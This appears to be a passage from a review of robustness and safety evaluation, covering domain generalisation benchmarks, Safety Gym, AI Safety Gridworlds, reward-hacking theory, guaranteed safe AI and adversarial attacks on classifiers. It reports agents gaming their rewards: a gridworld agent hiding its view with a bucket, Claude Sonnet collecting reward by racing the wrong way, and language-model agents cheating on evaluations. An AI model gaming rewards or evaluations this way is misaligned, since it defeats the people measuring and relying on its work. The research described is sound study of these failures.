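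With squared loss, a case of this kind can be worked by hand. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1. The shape matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The intended predictor ignores colour and outputs 0.8 in the direction of the shape, with a mean squared error of 0.36 everywhere. A second predictor outputs 0.956 in the direction of the shape when the colour agrees with the shape, and 0.294 when it disagrees. No rescaling lowers its loss in either environment, so it meets the weaker condition. Its training error averages about 0.32, so the method selects it over the intended one.

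When the colour matches the label only 10% of the time, the intended predictor still has an error of 0.36, but the second predictor's error rises to 0.76. Ordinary training would have given 0.61, so the attempt at invariance increased the error here. All three predictors still pick the right label 90% of the time, and the higher errors come from the confidence that the outputs express. The failure depends on the numbers used. According to *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), the practical versions do find the intended predictor with Colored MNIST's original settings.

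*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for non-linear models, a predictor can agree with the ideal one on nearly all the training data and still be wrong almost every time in a new environment, unless the training environments cover the space of misleading features.

### Building a shifted test set

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's test photographs altered with noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and heavy JPEG compression, each at several strengths. The photographs keep their original labels, as they do under norm-bounded changes. ImageNetV2 is the repeat of ImageNet's original collection, on which models did worse but ranked in the same order. Its photographs are unaltered, so nobody can specify exactly how they differ from the originals.

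WILDS takes its shifts from applications. Its ten datasets include satellite images and tissue slides. In one, a model learns to recognise tumours on slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from others. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits WILDS with showing that large gaps remained on natural shifts even for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks.

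Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed mainly to standardise a testing procedure. It collects seven image datasets, each divided into domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trains on all but one of the domains and is tested on the one left out. Researchers had been comparing algorithms for this task using different networks, often without saying how they chose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. If they used the test domain to choose them, they were no longer testing on an unseen domain.

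DomainBed therefore treats the choice of settings as part of the algorithm. Each algorithm got 20 random settings per test domain, and one of three rules picked the winner:

- The best accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains.
- The best average accuracy when each training domain in turn is left out.
- The best accuracy on held-back examples from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark method, though it indicates how much better selection might help.

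They ran the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. Ordinary training, with a larger network and more varied image alterations than earlier papers had used, beat the best published results they compared it with on four datasets. When all nine algorithms got the same treatment, none beat it by more than a point on average. Some of the results were as follows, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Seven datasets, first rule | Colored MNIST, first rule | Colored MNIST, oracle |
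|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Worst-group training | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL (matches feature statistics across domains) | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

The Colored MNIST columns show that IRM had no advantage even on the dataset built to illustrate it, unless the experimenters used the test domain to choose its settings. The likely reason is that settings that let the network use colour score well on held-back examples from the training domains. So an objective can be right for a problem and still achieve nothing if researchers choose its settings using the old objective.

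Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left open the possibility that specialised methods could work. They noted that rival methods might also gain from better networks, and that every such algorithm depends on an untestable assumption about what stays the same. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the protocol because the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the supposedly unseen domain.

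The main result has mostly held up in later work. Vuong, Vo and colleagues found in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) that specialised algorithms still often fail to beat ordinary training consistently. They attribute this to guarantees that assume many, or even infinitely many, diverse training domains. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that specialised methods suit simple misleading cues that shift strongly, such as colour, and have more trouble with the subtle shifts typical of DomainBed. Even on a version of Colored MNIST, IRM scored only slightly higher than ordinary training, with 72% against 69% on 500 examples and 91% against 90% on 2,000.

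### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

When a new training method raises accuracy on a shifted test set, the model may have become more robust, or it may simply be better at the task. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two. They plotted ordinary models' accuracy on the standard test set against their accuracy on the shifted one and fitted a line on a transformed scale. The line gives a baseline $\beta$, the shifted accuracy one would expect from a given standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is whatever it achieves beyond that:

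$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76% is more accurate on the shifted set than one that falls from 80% to 75%. But if ordinary models with the same standard accuracies typically reach 82% and 70% on the shifted set, the first model has an effective robustness of −6 points and the second +5. Because a method could raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a model's accuracy on the shifted set.

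"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports tests of 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Of these, 78 had ordinary training, 86 had some treatment meant to make them robust, and 30 had much more training data. The tests examined whether models with high robustness to synthetic changes also had high effective robustness to natural ones. On ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for norm-bounded attacks, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

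One reason for caution is that there was little variation on ImageNetV2 left to predict, because standard accuracy already predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly for ordinary models. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness was 2.1 points. The model with that score, like the runners-up, was trained on far more data than usual. But a different model trained on 300 million images scored −0.23, so the amount of data alone does not explain the gain. In the best case, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

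Some robustness gains did transfer. Adversarially trained models were unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset, but their accuracy there was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without adversarial training. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, training with a combination of synthetic image alterations gave 11.2 points. So the 2020 evidence counts against using an average over corruptions as a general measure of robustness, but it doesn't show that every synthetic test is uninformative.

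Synthetic tests also have uses that don't depend on this correlation. Experimenters can apply them automatically to any labelled picture with almost no effort, and can control what changes and by how much. If accuracy falls sharply under blur but not under fog, an engineer knows to investigate blur, whereas a drop on ImageNetV2 doesn't show which change in the pictures caused it. Taori and colleagues said explicitly that their results were not a reason to stop studying corruptions or attacks.

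Choosing the corruptions to suit the purpose seems to help. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections predicted natural robustness much better than others. For programs that label every part of a street scene, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared scores under synthetic corruptions with scores on real pictures taken in bad weather and at night. The correlation was very strong, and the paper concludes that photographing the shifts is unnecessary. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the comparison uses performance itself, and part of the correlation may only reflect that better models do better everywhere. Effective robustness was meant to correct for this.

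### Models trained on the web

By 2025, vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, had the highest scores on shifted images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared models and found that vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places. The best reached 87%, against 79% for the best large-scale model trained on images without captions or labels. However, a test set is shifted only relative to some training data, and these models may have trained on similar images, since sketches and cartoons are common on the web. Their higher scores may therefore not be the progress that specialised objectives had failed to deliver.

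Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this on CLIP, a well-known model of this kind. They labelled thousands of web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained a classifier on these labels, and used it to extract 57 million natural images from a public web collection. Then they trained one CLIP model on those and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the same collection, of which roughly 8% to 14% were renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The accuracies were:

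| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained without renditions did at least as well on natural images but less than half as well on renditions. The ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold at larger scales, though this is an extrapolation because leading models train on far more data. Training on sketches is a perfectly good way to get a program that recognises sketches. The result matters for a claim that the model will cope with something new, because the high score on renditions came largely from training on similar images.

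The older benchmarks are therefore much less informative for large models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) judges the standard ones too easy for these models and names contamination from pretraining as a possible reason. Large models still have trouble under more specialised conditions. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a language model to design corruptions for six fields of use, and found that robustness varied substantially between models.

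### When better models do worse

The close fit seen in 2020 between standard and shifted accuracy became known as "accuracy on the line". Many took it to mean that cues like the colour in Colored MNIST are rare in practice, since models that exploit such cues should have higher standard accuracy but lower shifted accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the overall fit can hide subsets of the shifted data on which the correlation is negative. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each of several datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and for a collection of chest X-rays. They recorded which shifted examples each model got right, then searched for a subset on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with standard accuracy.

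For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between models' performance on familiar X-rays and on the full new set was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the new set, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on the subset. For example, models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs.

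A search for a negative correlation can find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation again on models not used in the search. It stayed negative, even for models with different architectures. Random subsets still had a positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the negative subsets were not just collections of hard or mislabelled pictures. The importance of the effect varies a good deal. In the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

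They also tested vision-language models without further training, and the correlations on the same subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the models' training data from the web may have included both the "familiar" and the "new" images, or neither. The comparison therefore no longer separates old data from new.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the strength of ordinary training in DomainBed. A model that sees cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise the background, but a test exposes this only if some cows stand on sand. The paper's audit of the leading datasets found that most probably do not contain a harmful reversal of this kind. Ordinary training would then do well because the shortcut still works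 in the test. Such a shortcut can still be a serious fault because, as the X-ray result shows, a cue can help on the test set as a whole while harming a large part of it.

Language models can show the same reversal. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model optimised for one distribution of problems beat its baseline on that distribution. Its lead shrank as the test problems became less similar in meaning to those it was optimised for, and on the least similar ones it fell below the baseline. Safety filters may have the same problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts by training them on all the available datasets but one and scoring them on the one left out. A random split would put prompts from the same dataset in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could score well by learning how each dataset's prompts are worded.

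## Constraints and specifications for systems that act

The objectives described so far score one answer at a time. A system that acts, such as a robot or a program that runs commands on a computer, also changes the situation it faces next, and it can do damage while it is still learning. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the system, called the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected total reward.

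### A limit on expected cost

A constrained decision process adds a cost that counts harm separately from reward. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, and $d$ for the highest cost allowed. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

Without the constraint, a designer who wants fewer collisions has to subtract a penalty for them from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can determine the right penalty before training. If it is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A limit on collisions is easier to state and check. It also fits how safety requirements usually work, because once unsafe behavior is rare enough, reducing it further hardly matters.

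But the limit applies to an average. Suppose a warehouse robot may have an average cost of 25 per shift, where a scraped box costs 1 and a crushed worker costs 20,000. Compare two policies:

| | Cost of 999 shifts in 1,000 | Cost of the remaining shift | Average cost | Average over the worst 1% of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20 each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Policy B | 0 each | 20,000 | 20 | 2,000 |

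Both policies meet the limit, and if B delivers slightly more boxes, B is the solution. One alternative is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a very high-cost shift. B would pass a cap of one such shift in a hundred, so the cap has to be tighter than that to exclude it. Another alternative is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst shifts. With a limit of 25 on the worst 1%, A passes and B fails. Ray and colleagues mention both alternatives but use a limit on average cost in their experiments.

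### Safety Gym

The best-known benchmark for this objective was OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a space that contains fragile vases, forbidden areas and moving obstacles. The robot is a sliding point, a wheeled car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. There are 18 environments with safety constraints and 9 without them for debugging. The layout changes at the start of every episode (one run of the task), so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

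By default, the cost is 1 for each time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, and Ray and colleagues allowed an average of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. This is simple to score, but it ignores severity, so a step spent touching a vase counts the same as one spent colliding with a moving obstacle. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy could also meet it by acting safely in 39 episodes and unsafely at every step of the fortieth.

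They recorded three numbers for each agent: its final reward, its final cost, and its average cost over the whole of training. Any agent over the limit ranks below every agent that keeps to it. Two of the algorithms they tested, PPO and TRPO, ignore costs. They also tested versions of both that maximise

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

and adjust the penalty $\lambda$ during training. The penalty rises while the cost is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is under it. The computer thus searches for the penalty that the designer could not choose in advance. A fifth algorithm, CPO, works out a new penalty from scratch at every update. The averages over the 18 environments, with PPO set to 1, were:

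| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adjusted penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with adjusted penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The agents that roughly kept to the limit earned a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. With Doggo they earned almost nothing, although Doggo learned to walk and reach its goals when training ignored the limit. CPO's failure was surprising because an earlier paper with Achiam as first author had found that it did better than adjusted penalties. The new comparison used three runs per environment and hand-tuned settings, so it is better evidence that the tasks were hard than that one algorithm beats another. Ray and colleagues also point out that algorithms of this type learn about unsafe events only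 by continuing to experience them. That is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous in the real-world training that the benchmark was meant to prepare for.

Some critics object that constraints don't remove the risk of misspecification, because somebody still has to write the cost function. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, for example, the cost function omits a vase in the scene, so the robot can hit it at no cost. Ray and colleagues reply that a cost function, like a reward, can be learned from human feedback. They also expect it to carry over better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. This reply is convincing for a few general prohibitions, but less so for harms that nobody thought to mention.

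By 2022 Safety Gym was among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), and other groups had made variants with more robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, a library that runs on newer software. The tasks changed less than the software. In the *SafeDreamer* (2023) experiments, for instance, the point and car robots still reach goals, press buttons and push boxes.

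### A visible reward and a hidden score

In Safety Gym, the learning algorithm receives the costs. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), published two years earlier, instead grades agents on a performance function $R^*$ that they never observe. The agents move around small grids and receive a visible reward $R$. A task is a robustness problem if $R$ and $R^*$ are the same, and a specification problem if they differ. In a specification problem, the difference represents whatever the designer forgot to put in the reward.

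One environment deals with side effects. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A box stands in the way, and walking into it pushes it one cell further. The hidden function subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can no longer move it back. The two routes compare as follows:

| Route | Steps | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
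|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, pushing the box into a corner | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Around, pushing the box sideways | 7 | 43 | 43 |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to collect the visible reward and ignored the box. In another environment, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but its reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered to it. Both algorithms learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which made every tomato look watered.

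The researchers expected these failures and did not blame the algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which had no way to learn that the box mattered. The result shows that an agent will accept a loss its designer cares about to save two steps if the reward omits that loss. The environments are more useful for testing methods that add something to the reward, such as a preference for reversible actions or feedback from people. A method that fails on a six-by-six grid is unlikely to work in a factory. Success on the grid is much weaker evidence that a method works elsewhere, because each performance function was written for one environment and a method could be tailored to it. Leike and colleagues wrote that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

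The hidden score also combines safety with task completion. An agent that stood still for all 100 steps would do no harm but score −100, while an agent that pushed the box into the corner would score 35.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) studied side effects in a larger world, where patterns of living cells develop by themselves. Its agents did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) describes the scoring, which compares the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed if the agent had done nothing. A perfect score is zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4. Leike and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent trained to minimise such a difference may avoid its task, or finish the task and then restore whatever would have happened without the agent.

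Researchers have since used the Gridworlds to test language models. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash written descriptions of five of them that did not mention safety. When prompted to navigate efficiently, Gemini pushed the box into the corner every time and Sonnet did so in most attempts. This is weak evidence of how careful the models are, since a person given the same instructions might well do the same.

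Gallego then had each model review its attempts and write rules for itself, over three rounds of three attempts. When the models saw only the visible reward, their median performance in the side-effects world was 35. When they also got a warning after each dangerous step, the median was 43, the best possible, and Sonnet correctly worked out that the dangerous move was entering the box's cell from the north. In a boat race with a one-way track, reviewing the reward alone lowered Sonnet's score from 20 without review to a median of −10, because it began to collect reward by going the wrong way.

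The warnings came from the hidden function, so somebody must already be able to recognise every dangerous step. Gallego replies that recognising danger is easier than writing a rule that prevents it. This is plausible when the danger is a box pushed into a corner, but less so when the harm appears weeks later. False alarms mattered more in some environments than in others. In one, a shortcut carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. With false warnings on a fifth of the harmless steps, Sonnet scored 17 out of a possible 41 there, no better than without any warnings.

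### When a better proxy score means a worse result

The visible reward in a Gridworld is a proxy for the hidden one, and optimising it sometimes does harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it could be safe to optimise a proxy at all. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

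A proxy is hackable if a change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

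This holds only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. Suppose it can also choose at random. One policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom with probability 0.9, for an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.9. The proxy is now hackable because it ranks the attic policy higher even though that policy has the lower true reward.

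Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. A constant proxy is unhackable but useless. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, all states reachable, a reward that depends only on the current step, and policies whose actions depend only on the current state. Given these assumptions, the result holds regardless of how the environment responds to actions.

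The proof is short if a policy may also choose between other policies at random at the start and follow its choice throughout. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Let the mixture $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise, so that its expected reward rises steadily with $\lambda$ under both rewards. Any policy $\pi$ earns the same true reward as some mixture $\pi_\alpha$ and the same proxy reward as some mixture $\pi_\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, the mixture halfway between them would do better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, and the proxy would be hackable. So $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies the same way.

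Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. The theorem still applies to the set of policies that come close to the best proxy reward, and to the set of policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets leave room to vary the action probabilities slightly in every direction. But if the set is finite, such as the set of all policies without any randomness, and contains at least two policies that behave differently, then every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the owner who rewards only the attic has still chosen a hackable one.

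Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is "arguably too strict". A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though no dishwashing robot is likely to find that policy in training. Hackability means only that hacking is possible, and the theorem does not estimate how often training will lead to it. They also wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, but that was in 2022, before language-model agents that cheat on their evaluations. They advised using a learned reward to find a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

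*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from an existing policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the existing one. By this definition, a proxy can rank many policies wrongly and still be safe to optimise if the resulting policy improves on the existing one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the 2022 definition, and proves that its repaired rewards satisfy it under stated conditions. The meaning of a claim that a reward "cannot be hacked" therefore depends on which definition it uses.

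### Guaranteed safe AI

If testing can miss failures and proxies are nearly always hackable, one might try to prove that a system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general design for doing this. The seventeen researchers included Szegedy, who had led the early work on adversarial examples. The design has three parts, illustrated here with an invented example of software that sets the dose of an insulin pump:

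1. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. For the pump, it would give the possible responses of a patient's blood sugar to insulin, meals and exercise.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in 100,000 per year.
3. A verifier checks the system against the specification within the world model and produces evidence that other people can audit. This can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that gets more reliable with more computation.

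The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it is uncertain, it should allow for more effects than will occur, if feasible. If the designers don't know which world model is right, they may use several, or a probability distribution over them.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, but only if conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per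 decade.

The main objection is that a proof covers only the model and specification as written. A proof about the pump would not cover a blocked tube if the world model left out the tubes. Certificates for classifiers have already failed this way, for example on the digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very hard to measure the state of the world accurately enough for a strong proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving an AI system will not cause biological harm would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't think this can replace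 other safety work.

The proposal partly addresses this, since its models are meant to err on the side of including too many effects. As with the conservative certificates for classifiers, the drawback is that the verifier will fail to approve some safe systems. A very strong proof also does not make up for doubts about the model. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, a proof that failures are rarer than one in a million under the model only bounds the overall chance of failure at about 1%.

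Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen, replied to Dickson's post, agreeing with most of its specific points but drawing different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI systems that are far better at mathematics, so the slow uptake of formal methods in the past may be a poor guide to the future. For self-driving cars, Omohundro wants formal models of every level, from chips and operating systems to the AI and its social setting, and he wants manufacturers to provide certificates that a computer can check.

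Max Tegmark, another of the seventeen, describes an experiment in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network learned to add numbers, and an automated procedure extracted the algorithm it had learned as a Python program. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The experiment shows that it is possible to prove something about what a neural network has learned, but it doesn't resolve Dickson's objection, because addition has an exact specification and needs no model of the outside world. Better mathematics will make proofs easier, but people will still have to find out how patients, drivers and microbes behave.

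### Programmes and results up to 2026

The largest test of the idea among the programmes discussed here was Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at ARIA, a British government research agency. Its Technical Area 2 was to fund a team to develop machine learning for a general-purpose version of the three-part design. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the selection for the second phase (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities it needed would probably arrive without a dedicated team. The programme moved its effort to Technical Area 1, which builds the mathematical and software tools.

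In 2026 Dalrymple's leadership ended and the programme turned towards applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications are likely to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and the tools have yet to mature into open infrastructure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* also lists balancing an energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials as aims. Software and chips are sensible places to start because engineers can often write down exactly what a component should do. Critics of the larger proposal already consider proofs useful in these fields, so success there would not settle the dispute about the wider world.

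Research on world models has made some progress on the harder part. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) envisions agents that learn models open to formal analysis, and cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with a measurable error. Knowing the error helps a verifier, though the measurement still has to hold in the situations the agent will meet. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns against judging such a model only by the accuracy of its predictions. Mistakes can also enter through the agent's observations, memory, evaluation of plans or execution of them, and later updates to the model can preserve these mistakes.

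## Measuring robustness by attacking the model

Accuracy under attack is normally an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because an attack can miss damaging changes. A weaker search misses more of these changes, so the model looks more robust.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, and some allowed change would fool it on 60 of those 90. Its robust accuracy is 30%. Researchers who attack it might get these results:

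| Attack | Pictures on which it succeeds | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One large step along the gradient | 10 | 80% |
| Many small steps along the gradient | 40 | 50% |
| Random search without gradients | 35 | 55% |
| Small steps and random search, counting either success | 55 | 35% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Combining two attacks helps because each succeeds on some pictures where the other fails. Even the combined figure is 5 points too high, and a reader couldn't tell this from the results.

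Occasionally a certificate narrows the range by proving a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Most networks have no certificate nearly as tight.

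### Defences that hide the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A designer can stop them by making the gradient useless, but this technique, called gradient masking, does not make the network more robust. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network receives the picture. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel to 0.56 makes it round to 0.6, so an attacker can still change what the network receives.

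In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked whether nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on unusable gradients. The developers of all nine had claimed that their defences could withstand a white-box attacker, who knows the network and the defence in full. The study excluded defences with proofs of robustness. Seven of the nine relied on unusable gradients.

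Some of the seven included a step like the rounding above. The attackers ran each picture through the whole defence as usual, but when they worked backwards to get the gradient, they treated the extra step as if it had left the picture unchanged. If $g$ is the extra step and $f$ is the rest of the network, this amounts to

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The approximation is reasonable when $g(x)$ is close to $x$. Each step of the search is then only slightly wrong, and enough steps still lead to an image that fools the model.

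Other defences transformed the picture at random, which made the gradient from a single run unreliable, so the attackers averaged it over many runs. Still others put the picture through a long clean-up procedure in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control, so the attackers searched only among pictures that the procedure would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence within the limits originally set for its attacker. Of the seven defences that hid gradients, they defeated six completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, reducing it to 55%. Some of the six were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The other two defences both used forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original claim.

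### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues made such attacks the core of their 2019 advice on evaluation. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, consider what could defeat it, and attack it that way. Running existing attacks with their usual settings is not enough, because their makers tuned them against earlier defences.

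The same advice includes sanity checks that can expose a faulty test even if nobody has found a better attack. One is to allow larger changes. Every change within a limit of 4 steps out of 255 is also within a limit of 8, so the best attack at 8 must succeed at least as often. If the measured success rate falls, the search is missing attacks that work. With no limit, the success rate should reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the picture with a picture of something else.

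Another check compares gradient attacks with black-box attacks, which only query the model and observe its output. A white-box attacker, who also knows the model's internals, can still run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack can't be weaker. If a gradient attack does worse than a search without gradients, the defence is probably masking the gradients. These checks can reveal a flawed test, but passing them doesn't prove that a test is sound. Carlini and colleagues warned that a completely ineffective defence might pass their whole checklist.

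*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers using adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper also re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but the new attacks got past all thirteen. The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. It does show that an adaptive attack reported in a paper is weak evidence that somebody tried hard to break the defence.

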